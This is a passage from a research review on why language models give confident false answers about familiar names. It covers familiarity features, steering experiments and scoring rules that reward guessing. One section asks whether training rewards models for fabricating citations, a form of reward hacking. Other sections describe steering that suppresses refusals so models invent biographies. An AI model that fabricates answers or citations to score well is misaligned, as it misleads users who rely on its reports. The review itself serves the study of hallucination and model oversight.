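| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The way the researchers sorted the errors explains part of this contrast. They counted an error as associated if it depended on the name at least as much as a typical correct answer does, so the flow of information from the name would be expected to look similar. But the sorting doesn't explain why a probe trained on 2,000 examples did so poorly at separating true from false answers that depend on the name. It scored 0.69, which is better than chance, so the activations contain some sign of the difference, but only a weak one.

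Fame changes which kind of error a model makes. For the least-viewed people, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors, compared with 34% and 14% for the most-viewed people. The overall error rate was about half as high for the most-viewed people, but the associated share of errors rose from about 1% to 29%.

Training a model to refuse had the same problem. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. But it refused only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, slightly less often than it refused questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%).

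A familiar part of a name can also lead a model to a confident error about someone it has never encountered. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people and controlled how often a surname determined an attribute, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. They trained small models on half of these people. As surnames became more reliable clues, probes and confidence measures got worse at detecting false answers, and models trained to say "I don't know" did so less often for people they hadn't seen. Models with up to a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones.

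### Certainty and knowledge as separate axes

Errors can differ in whether the model has stored the right answer and in how certain it is of the wrong one. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, treat these as two independent axes, which gives four kinds of error:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer stored | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Right answer not stored | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

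The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on trivia questions. A model counted as knowing an answer if it answered the question correctly six times out of six, and as not knowing it if it failed all six times. The researchers then put the questions each model knew into other prompts, most of them harmless, and the models got 4–14% of the questions wrong. Llama, for example, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

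Failing six times doesn't prove that a model lacks a fact, since Calderon and colleagues found many stored facts that models couldn't recall. But Simhi and colleagues checked their division of the errors by shifting activations toward those typical of correct answers. On one set of questions, this corrected 13–21% of the errors where the model knew the answer and only 5–7% of the others, so the two groups do differ.

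Certainty is harder to divide, because it comes in degrees. The researchers measured it in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token, and set the cutoff that best separated errors from correct answers. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known answers were above the cutoff. The recurrence of these errors across prompts is stronger evidence than their existence, since any cutoff on an imperfect measure will leave some errors on the wrong side. With the probability measure, the sets of high-certainty errors from two different prompts overlapped by 26–41%, compared with 5–14% for randomly chosen errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also found high-certainty errors on known answers in Llama and Gemma models.

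Neither axis measures familiarity. A model can be certain and wrong about the polar bear even when its familiarity with Greenland is not in doubt. To study the Karpathy error, researchers would also need to measure how strongly the model recognizes the name, and none of these studies took all three measurements on the same questions.

### The human dissociation, or only frequency?

How often a model sees a fact during training affects its later answers, and the evidence for this is now experimental, not just correlational. Hu and colleagues had proposed that frequent associations override the facts in a question, but they did not measure the associations. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested the idea by training three models further on 50 pairs of invented people who shared most of their facts. They varied how often one shared fact appeared for one person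 relative to the other. The more uneven the exposure, the more the models' later choices favored the more frequent association. On the study's scale, the effect grew from 0.03 to 0.23 in Qwen2.5, from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral-3, and only from 0.00 to 0.06 in Llama 3.2.

Frequency could also produce familiarity without facts, even if models have no separate familiarity process. Suppose a model needs about 50 mentions to learn anything, whether a name or a birthplace. If an athlete's name appears in 1,000 articles and their birthplace in only 20 of them, the model will recognize the name but won't have learned the birthplace. A bigger model might need only 15 mentions, and would then learn both. This account predicts the main Bielik results, that recognition is near its ceiling in every model and correct answers increase with model size.

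The human evidence includes losses in both directions. ME kept familiarity without the facts, and NB kept recollection but had poor familiarity. The measurements in models show only the first pattern, in which a name is familiar but the facts are missing. None of these studies reports a model that reliably retrieves facts about a person whose name its own signal marks as unfamiliar.

But an effect of frequency is compatible with a separate familiarity signal. Exposure makes names more familiar to people too, and in Burton's network it does so by strengthening a link that is distinct from the links to biography. The comparison depends on whether a model has a signal about the name that is separate from its retrieval of the facts. Right answers were hard to tell from wrong ones among the famous athletes tested on Bielik, which suggests that the signal is separate, though 42 names are too few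 to be sure. The signal also rises with exposure, at least in the Polish-adapted models. The computational version of the comparison requires both of these, and also that the signal helps determine whether the model answers. Establishing this last point takes an intervention rather than a correlation, such as the one in Brzezinka's follow-up, which found that pushing Gemma-4's activations along a familiarity direction changes how often the model refuses.

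## Changing the signal: experiments that make models refuse or invent

If a familiarity signal helps determine whether a model answers, changing the signal should change how often the model refuses, even when the question stays the same. Several teams have tested this since 2024. Strong changes to the signal often have this effect, and can make a model refuse a question about a famous athlete or write a biography of someone who doesn't exist. It is less certain that the signal affects refusals at its ordinary strength.

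### Features for players, films, songs and cities

Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had Gemma 2 complete sentences about them, such as one naming the director of *12 Angry Men*. They searched for features that were active at the last token of a name. A feature for known names scored well if it was active on a large share of known names and a small share of unknown ones. Features for unknown names were scored the opposite way. They ranked each feature by its worst score across the four kinds of name, to avoid picking features that worked only for films, say.

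The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of names. In Gemma 2 2B, the top feature for unknown names was active on the invented player Wilson Brown and on "Turquoise Submarine", while the top feature for known names was active on "Yellow Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it refuse almost 100% of the time for every kind of name. Strengthening the known-name feature lowered refusals only slightly, though it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. When they edited the model's weights so that no part of it could write to the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply. This edit is useful evidence because it removes a signal rather than adding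 one.

They had found these features in the base version, which had no chat training. So the model separated known from unknown names before anyone taught it to refuse, and chat training probably connected refusals to that distinction.

The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-name feature didn't lower refusals. The effects also depended on the strength of the steering. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B said that Leo Barnhorst, a player it didn't know, was born in Berlin. Weak steering toward "unknown" changed the answer to "Germany", and steering twice as strong made the model decline to answer. At much higher strengths, its replies began with stray characters and it changed the player's name to Leo Barnhart.

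### What counts as a known name

Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known only if the model got at least two attributes right, so they selected features that predict recall. A feature that tracks familiarity alone would also pass this selection, because models usually recall more facts about the names that appear most often in their training data.

Testing two kinds of name would distinguish these possibilities. One is a name that the model has seen thousands of times but can't give the requested facts about, so this definition counts it as unknown. The other is a rare name whose attributes are easy to guess, so it could count as known. For example, the model could guess the country of a city with a typically Polish name. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the model may guess attributes of things it doesn't know, or fail to recall the particular ones they checked, and say they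 wanted a reasonable division rather than a perfect one.

They also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature was active on 53% of the titles and the known-name feature on 6%. This confirms the features respond as expected to new names, but a song absent from the training data is both unfamiliar and unknown, so the test doesn't help with the definition.

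If the features represent the model's estimate of whether it can recall an answer, they are closer to a feeling of knowing than to familiarity. Steering them would then show that this estimate affects whether the model answers, which is less surprising than an effect of familiarity alone.

### A refusal that is on by default

Lindsey and colleagues reported a more detailed mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. They traced which features raised or lowered which others as the model began its reply. Asked which sport the invented Michael Batkin plays, the model starts to apologize, and the tracing suggests the following steps:

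1. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. The refusal is therefore on before the model has processed anything particular about the question.
2. The name's tokens, along with a general feature for first names, activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group. These also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.
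3. Meanwhile, the word "sport" activates features that push the model to name a sport.
4. Nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, so the apology wins.

When the model is asked about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate more general features for known people and known answers. These inhibit the "can't answer" group, which becomes weak or inactive, and the model answers "Basketball".

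To check this, the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The known-entity features for Jordan may have kept suppressing the refusal, or the link from unknown names to refusal could be weaker than it appears from the tracing. The successful interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

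### Josh Batson and Andrej Karpathy

The same features help explain why the model named a wrong paper for Andrej Karpathy but answered that it couldn't name one for Josh Batson.

For Batson, the "can't answer" features were active, supported by two features for unknown names, and none of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were active. Switching on those known-answer features suppressed the refusal and made the model invent a paper. Activating them more strongly increased the effect.

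For Karpathy, several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active without any intervention, though more weakly than for Jordan. They inhibited the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features. When the researchers substantially suppressed these known-entity and known-answer features, the inhibited features recovered, and eventually the model refused. So the features that respond to a recognized name were helping to prevent an appropriate refusal.

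This is the closest case in a language model to familiarity being mistaken for knowledge. The model recognized a name and gave a false answer, and an intervention linked the two. But this is one question about one person, and the "known answer" features may not mark familiarity alone. The model knew Karpathy's field, so the features could have been responding to that knowledge.

Lindsey and colleagues also question how far this counts as self-knowledge. The mechanism might reflect some awareness of the model's own knowledge, or the model might just be using who the person is to guess whether it is likely to have the answer. Psychologists who reject Hart's internal monitor think people make much the same guess, based on how familiar the question seems.

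### Steering a newer model in both directions

Brzezinka ran a larger steering experiment in 2026 on Gemma-4-12B, using the famous, obscure and invented athletes from the Bielik study. The familiarity direction was the average layer 30 activation for the famous athletes minus the average for the other two groups. Defining the groups by fame instead of correct answers makes the direction a better measure of exposure to the names, although a model also tends to know more about famous people.

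During each reply, Brzezinka added a multiple of this direction at every token position and counted refusals:

| Athletes | No steering | Toward "familiar" | Toward "unfamiliar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% | – |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | – |

Refusals for obscure and invented athletes combined fell from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of all of them. The refusal rate changed steadily as the push got stronger in either direction.

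Brzezinka's pushes were much smaller than the ones in Gemma 2, where Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the activations. Brzezinka scaled each push by the root mean square of the activations, which is their length divided by the square root of how many numbers they contain. With 3,840 numbers, a setting of 8 adds a vector 13% as long as the activations (8/√3,840), and a setting of 24 adds one 39% as long. However, Brzezinka pushed at every position, including the reply as the model wrote it, while Ferrando and colleagues changed only the end of the name and the tokens that close the prompt.

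Random directions of the same length never produced a refusal. At the strengths where familiarity steering had its full effect, they reduced every reply to nonsense. This shows that the familiarity direction is unusual, but random directions are a crude control, because a model that can't write sentences can't write a refusal. A direction for some other meaningful property, such as whether the athlete is alive, would have been a better comparison.

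The direction may also capture more than familiarity, because the famous group differs from the other two in popularity and partly in spelling. Brzezinka built the direction from the same athletes used to test it. A direction built from only some of them separated the remaining athletes nearly as well (AUROC 0.800 instead of 0.802), so it doesn't depend on particular names. But nobody has repeated the steering on new athletes.

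A second direction, which separates refused from answered questions at layer 44, had a weaker effect than the earlier familiarity direction, even though it distinguishes refusals more directly. Pushing the model away from refusal cut refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 36%. Pushing it toward refusal raised refusals for these athletes by only about 5 to 7 points and had no effect for famous athletes.

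Of the four model families in the study, only Gemma-4 ever refused to answer. The largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models each gave 1,600 answers, a quarter of them about invented names, without refusing once. In these models, then, the familiarity signal can't cause false answers by suppressing refusals. Gemma-4 refused 52–64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for cities, so its refusals depend on the subject as well as on familiarity.

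### A signal that is readable but doesn't steer

Some directions that separate known from unknown names don't control refusals. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?". From layer 5 onward, a probe perfectly distinguished these from questions about real things. But when the researchers steered the model with the average difference in activations between the two groups of questions, it refused less often and invented more. Amplifying a feature for unrecognized names by up to 50 times didn't change refusals either.

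This seems to contradict Ferrando and colleagues, who used the same model, but the layer of the intervention may explain the difference. The feature that had no effect was in layer 22 of 26, whereas the unknown-name feature that produced almost 100% refusals was in layer 15. A signal near the end of the model has few later layers left to influence, even if a probe can still read it.

Galeone and colleagues rely more on geometry. They built one direction from words that open cautious or confident replies and another from words that open refusals or direct answers. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.12 in Gemma 2 2B and no higher than 0.20 in three other models. But two directions with a low cosine can still affect the same behavior, because later layers can convert one into the other. In Gemma-4, the cosine between Brzezinka's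 familiarity and refusal directions was −0.14, yet pushing along the familiarity direction controlled refusals completely. Galeone and colleagues also conclude that the angle can't predict whether steering will work. One of their four models, Llama 3.2 1B, refused every invented name even though its angle was similar to the others.

Rotating the first direction 15 degrees toward the second made steering work better. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, such as the Treaty of Valmora, with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. But part of the steering directly raises the probability of words like "cannot", so the increase is weak evidence about whether familiarity normally leads to refusal.

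### Signals at their ordinary strength

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether Ferrando and colleagues' two features matter at values that occur naturally, without strong steering. They first confirmed the original result. Steering with the unknown-name feature raised refusals from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown names.

They then set the feature only at the last token of the name. Raising it to a high but natural level, near the top 5% of its usual values, changed refusals by 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Raising it to the level reached in the original steering, which is higher than any value it takes without intervention, increased refusals by 12 points.

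The more informative test swaps values between matched questions, one about a known name and one about an unknown name. Installing means copying the unknown name's value into the known-name question, which should raise refusals. Removing means copying the known name's value into the unknown-name question, which should lower them. Che and Li express each change as a share of the natural gap:

share = change in refusals after the swap / (refusals for unknown names − refusals for known names)

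If a model refuses 10% of the questions about known names and 50% of those about unknown names, and installing raises the 10% to 30%, the share is 20/40 = 0.5. As well as single features, they swapped a broader direction, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names:

| What they swapped | Natural gap | Installing | Removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown-name feature | 28 points | 0.12 | 0.07 |
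| Gemma 2 2B, known-name feature | 28 points | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, broader direction | 28 points | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, broader direction | 45 points | 0.89 | 0.07 |

None of the four results for the single features differs reliably from zero. Although steering with these features looks impressive, they account for little of the model's normal refusals.

The broader directions work much better. In Llama, giving a known name the value of an unknown one reproduced about 40 of the 45 points of the gap, without pushing the value along that direction outside its natural range. This is the best evidence so far that something like a familiarity signal, at ordinary strength, can produce refusals. But removing the signal had little effect, so Llama must have other ways to reach a refusal, or later layers must compensate. In Gemma, by contrast, removing the signal eliminated 61% of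 the gap, while installing it produced only 27%, which suggests that the signal is important there but needs support from other activity.

These swaps change one direction at one token in one layer, so they could miss a signal that is spread more widely. For example, Che and Li reduced refusals of harmful requests by only 5 points when they set a known refusal direction to zero at one layer and token, but by 45 points when they removed it everywhere. The same difference may explain why Ferrando and colleagues' edit to the weights had such a large effect.

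A further test comes closer to separating familiarity from stored facts by comparing a common and a rare name for the same subject, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* and "BFP4F". The model has the same facts stored whichever name is used. Across 500 pairs, accuracy was 11 points higher with the common name, which also activated the known-name feature more strongly. Copying all the activations at the end of the common name into the question with the rare name recovered nearly all of that gain, but copying only the feature's value recovered none of it. The feature therefore varies with a name's familiarity even when the subject is the same, but it doesn't make the facts easier to recall. It could still be an estimate of recall, since recall was better for the common names.

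All the models in these steering and swapping experiments are older or smaller than the leading commercial ones. Replications also disagree. Che and Li cite work by Caio Vicentino on a Qwen model, in which steering a single feature didn't make the model's confidence more accurate, and removing several features increased false answers. Galeone and colleagues found that the same steering had much less effect in Gemma 2 9B than in the 2B version. Gemma-4-12B is easy to steer despite being larger, but one model doesn't establish a trend.

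Even with these uncertainties, interventions answer an objection that no probe can. A probe may detect that the model is about to refuse, rather than the state of its knowledge. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined this for probes that predict whether a model will fail to answer correctly, where refusals count as failures along with wrong answers. On one set of questions, its Llama model refused 63% of the time and its Qwen model 2%. When refusals were left out, the Llama probe's advantage over predictions based on the question text fell from 24.9 points to 20.8, so most of that advantage came from telling right answers from wrong ones. This still doesn't show that Llama uses the information.

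### A gate and a search

In Koriat and Levy-Sadot's account, a familiar question makes people search their memory, and what they find then raises or lowers their feeling of knowing. In Claude, familiarity instead suppresses a refusal, so the model can give whatever answer it has ready. Familiarity doesn't start the search for that answer, since the features that promote the name of a sport are also active for the unfamiliar name Batkin.

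This difference matters for false answers because a person who searches their memory after finding a name familiar can find nothing and say so. In the Karpathy case, once the refusal was suppressed, the model gave the most plausible title it could produce for a deep learning researcher. The mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues traced has no step that checks whether the person wrote the paper.

Ferrando and colleagues' work on attention is closer to the human account. In Gemma 2, some attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, carry attributes from the name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names than unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made later heads attend less to the name, even a known one, and strengthening the known-name feature made them attend more. The signal may therefore affect how much the model retrieves, as well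 as whether it refuses.

The researchers compared these changes with steering by ten random features. The known-name feature raised attention significantly more than all ten in both Gemma 2 models and more than seven of the ten in Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-name feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but more than only one in Gemma 2 9B, where the second-best feature did much better. In the Gemma models, this steering was still strong, but at most a quarter of the strength that produced the refusals.

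A refusal mechanism that depends on the name also limits what training can fix. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse using 1,000 "associated" errors, which draw on real links to the person. It then refused only 33% of new questions of that kind, compared with 82% for unassociated errors. It seems much easier to teach a model to say "I don't know" about strangers than about people it recognizes.

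## Where the comparison fails

A model that credits Andrej Karpathy with the wrong paper and a student who mistakes Sebastian Weisdorf for a celebrity both make a mistake about a name they recognize. But the model learned the name differently, has no memory of encountering it, may feel nothing, and can't think about it overnight. Each difference weakens the comparison only to the extent that it changes the explanation for the mistake.

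### Facts with no memory of learning them

When the passenger on the bus works out that a familiar man is the butcher, he may also remember a particular visit to the shop. A language model retrieves no such memory when it completes "Michael Jordan" with "basketball". *Position: Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI* (2026) attributes hallucination partly to this gap. It argues that models lack "episodic metadata", or information about where their knowledge came from, and so can't distinguish what they know from what they don't.

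But most of what people know about each other is semantic memory, including the facts that patient ME couldn't recall, and semantic memory usually has no such record either. Amnesia is also evidence against the claim that missing memories of events lead to invented answers. According to *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, healthy people and amnesic patients who don't confabulate both normally answer "I don't know" to questions such as what they did on March 13, 1985.

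Models may also keep some trace of when they learned a name. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with meaningless strings and trained Llama 3.2 1B on facts about them in six successive stages. A probe distinguished first-stage names from last-stage names with over 90% accuracy, even for names the researchers hadn't used to build it. With some extra training, the model itself could identify the right stage about 80% of the time. Thirty more rounds of training on all the names mixed together reduced the probe's accuracy to about 63% but didn't erase the signal.

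This trace is a poor guide to when the model saw a name. Training on one group of names for 15 rounds instead of 5 moved that group toward the "recent" end, so the signal mixes recency with amount of exposure. The direction that separates names the model has seen from names it has never seen also puts the six stages in the right order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the known-name signal Ferrando and colleagues found may come from the same mechanism. I think the result is better evidence for graded familiarity than for anything like recollection.

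In the false fame experiment, students who remembered reading the name Sebastian Weisdorf on a list of non-famous names could reject it as famous. A language model does not remember reading a name, so it can discount a familiar one in this way only if it has stored the name's source as a fact, for example that the name belongs to a character in a novel.

### One meeting or many

Those students had read each name once. A language model learns names through a long series of small weight changes. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) follows this process in small transformers trained on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and a university.

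The models first learned how common each attribute value was overall. Their performance then stalled, for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before they learned which facts belonged to whom. During the stall, the models developed the attention patterns that carry information from a name to an attribute. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the stall disappeared.

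Errors about names that weren't in the training data are more revealing, because they can't come from familiarity with those names. A model with no information about a person should fall back on the overall frequencies, so if four birthplaces are equally common, it should give each a probability of 25%. But as soon as the models began to learn facts about the people in their training data, they also became overconfident about people who weren't in it, and predicted wrong attributes for them. They were less confident about these people than about those in the training data, so they did treat the two groups differently.

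Familiarity with a name also affects whether a model can learn anything new about it. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained existing models further on updated facts. How often an entity had appeared in the original training data was the strongest predictor of whether the model learned or kept the update. The models learned facts about frequent entities briefly and then lost them, and barely learned facts about rare ones. Frequency can also help a model guess an answer it doesn't know. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found a correlation of 0.62 between land area and number of mentions across 215 countries and territories, both on logarithmic scales. A model could therefore do fairly well at naming the larger of two countries by choosing the one it has seen more often, much as Jacoby's students took a familiar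 name for a famous one.

Training on a single text can still change how a model uses a word. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), a model trained on one text with the keyword "vermilion" went on to use the word for the color of human skin, polluted water and sand. The new text interfered with the model's old knowledge, whereas people don't start misusing a word this way after meeting it once. A fact in the prompt, which a model can use immediately, is a closer match to a person's single encounter with a name. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) uses this as its standard of comparison when it trains a model on 20 facts, one after another. But reading a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model won't recognize a name from that prompt in the next conversation.

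The way models learn probably also makes the pure butcher case, recognition with no other knowledge of the person, rare in them. Someone can see a stranger's face on a bus every day and learn nothing else about them, but a text that mentions a name usually includes some information about the person. A model that recognizes a name therefore tends to know a few facts about the person but not the one it was asked for, as with Karpathy.

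### Feelings and functions

Mandler's passenger feels sure, and a person in a tip-of-the-tongue state feels the word coming. *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory* describes the retrieval of such memories as accompanied by a conscious re-experience of the event. In the model studies, by contrast, Fu and colleagues' "feeling of knowing" is a ratio of two probabilities, and the steering experiments count refusals. Neither measure is evidence for or against a model feeling anything.

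Much of the human evidence, such as Yonelinas's estimates of familiarity, also concerns function. Comparing outcomes or computations doesn't require a claim about experience, but it does require careful definitions. If a tip-of-the-tongue state is a feeling about retrieval, as Cleary and Schwartz hold, recall failures alone can't show that a model has one.

A model's own reports don't settle whether it feels anything, either. Models learn from many human descriptions of half-remembered names and can reproduce them, and Park and colleagues changed what models reported about their knowledge by rewarding different reports. Explaining false answers only requires knowing whether something in the model detects that the fact is missing and whether this affects the reply. In the passenger, a feeling does both, but a signal without any feeling could do the same.

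### Why guessing pays

A person who can't place a face can keep trying, admit it, or change the subject, whereas a language model has to produce a next token whatever its activations contain. That alone doesn't force it to invent an answer, because it can also output "I don't know." Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace invented answers to the way developers train and test models.

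Their argument begins with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only know the ones it has seen. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives an estimate of how many it has missed. If s is the share of training examples that are one-off facts of this kind, and N is the number of examples, then for birthdays, with at least 99% probability,

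error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here 364 is the number of wrong dates, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text. With s = 0.20 and N = 100 million, the error rate is at least 0.18 − δ. Pretraining keeps δ small. Later training can make δ large by teaching the model to decline to answer, so these errors aren't inevitable in a finished chatbot.

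The argument works better for birthdays than for publications. Most papers appear repeatedly, in reference lists and on their authors' web pages, so few should be one-off facts, yet models often invent references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and suggest that neural networks may store such facts less reliably than a database would. The wrong paper given for Karpathy is one of these less well explained errors.

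Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but most tests give no credit for it. Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions. One declines the other 40. The second guesses and is right 10% of the time, which gives it 4 more right answers and 36 wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns nothing, the scores depend on the penalty for a wrong answer:

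| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that declines | Model that guesses | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 64 | 0% |
| 1 | 60 | 28 | 50% |
| 3 | 60 | −44 | 75% |
| 9 | 60 | −260 | 90% |

The last column is based on the average score of a guess. If a guess has probability p of being right and a wrong answer loses L points, the average score is p − (1 − p)L, which is positive when p is above L/(1 + L). Without a penalty, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better on average than declining to answer.

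Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows the effect on rankings by comparing two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, ranks higher on accuracy, with 24% right compared with 22% for GPT-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini got 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and declined to answer 52%. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4.

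A test score doesn't by itself change a model's weights. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes between using tests to choose which models to release and using them as rewards during training. Only the second directly trains a model to answer every time.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for signs that training rewards models for fabricating citations, using 900 questions about law, science and medicine. For a third of the questions, no correct source existed. The fabrication rate was 4.8% in base models and 56.7% in models with later training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the trained models but not in the three original base models, and the difference between these effects was 47.8 percentage points. Asking for citations also raised the rate more than asking for a longer answer did.

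These results show that inability isn't the only cause of fabrication, but they don't show that rewards are the other cause. The trained models may just have followed the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi had also predicted that later training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting, but it didn't. Testing the effect of rewards directly would require changing them during training.

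*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that better scoring can't fix the problem, because a transformer can't detect that an answer lacks support and can only learn the contexts in which "I don't know" tends to appear. The claim about detection goes too far, since Gemma 2 had features for known and unknown names before any chat training. The paper may be right that transformers learn only from context, but people may rely on indirect cues too, as Reder and Koriat argued.

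Reasoning before answering lets a model do some searching. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten attempts, whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted one. Reasoning also recovers many facts that models store but don't produce directly. But it doesn't change how answers are scored, so when the search finds nothing, a guess still scores higher than "I don't know" wherever wrong answers aren't penalized.

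### Patients who confabulate

Patients who confabulate, unlike students who bluff in exams, don't know they are making things up. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* calls their condition "honest lying". Patients with frontal damage may describe, usually with conviction, events that never happened or that no longer matter. Some act on them, and one might leave to catch a train to a job from decades ago. The damage typically includes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner side of the frontal lobes. Common causes include a burst aneurysm in a nearby artery and Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows heavy drinking and a lack of vitamin B1.

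Clinicians distinguish spontaneous confabulations from provoked ones, which come in reply to a question. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, healthy people sometimes produce milder, momentary confabulations. A chatbot writes only when prompted, so all its false answers resemble provoked confabulations.

One influential explanation is a failure of monitoring, which *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* attributes to Moscovitch and Melo and to Gilboa and colleagues, among others. A cue brings something to mind, and a separate process should check whether it is true and answers the question. The patient on the way to the old job has retrieved a real memory without recognizing that the job ended long ago. This failure would also explain why these patients are confident in their false memories, which *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological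 treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017) describes as coming with "great feelings of rightness".

Other accounts explain the same patient differently. The temporality theory, described in *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia*, holds that the patient has a true memory but has lost track of when the event happened. Armin Schnider proposes that the brain normally filters out thoughts that don't refer to present reality, and that this filter has failed. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* reports that patients who act on their confabulations do no worse on tests of executive function, such as planning and self-control, than equally amnesic patients who don't confabulate. This finding counts against explaining confabulation as amnesia plus general frontal impairment, but confabulation could still be explained by the failure of one specific monitor.

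Patients who confabulate don't fill every gap in their memory. Asked who was president of Mexico in 1975, they say they don't know, like everyone else. The oldest explanation of confabulation, that patients fill gaps to avoid embarrassment, therefore accounts for some momentary confabulations at most. The Bielik models, by contrast, described invented athletes hundreds of times and almost never refused. The patients show no comparable tendency to describe complete strangers.

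Some errors about familiar names are more like the patient's. A model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace draws on a real link between him and the city, much as the patient draws on a real job, and in both cases the true information doesn't apply. The outcomes are similar, but nobody has shown that a model has a monitor that could break in the same way.

### Confabulation or hallucination?

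In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, so the word is a poor fit for a language model stating the wrong birthplace. Kalai and colleagues use the word but note that these errors differ fundamentally from the human experience. Smith, Greaves and Panch argue in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (2023) that a more carefully chosen metaphor would help people understand these systems better. "Confabulation" at least concerns memory and speech, but researchers haven't settled on it, and in one survey 40% preferred "fabrication".

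Researchers who do call model errors confabulations disagree about what the word means. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines a confabulation as a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, so that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes doesn't. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word for a confident error that no rephrasing, instruction or sampling setting corrects. They would call the sotorasib error a "semantic illusion", because the model can get it right. A misconception that a model learned from bad data and repeats every time is a confabulation under their definition but not under the first.

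Neither definition captures the patients' distinctive pattern of using real memories in the wrong place and admitting ignorance elsewhere. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* calls the resemblance between model errors and psychiatric symptoms superficial, but identifies a shared ability to fill in gaps. The patients said "I don't know" when asked about Mexico, so it is doubtful that gap-filling is what their confabulation and model errors have in common. The broad definition of confabulation, any false answer given as if known, is safer because it implies no particular cause.

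### Memory, monitoring or policy?

A false answer could come from a fault in any of three places, and each diagnosis suggests a different remedy:

| Fault | What goes wrong | What should reduce false answers |
|---|---|---|
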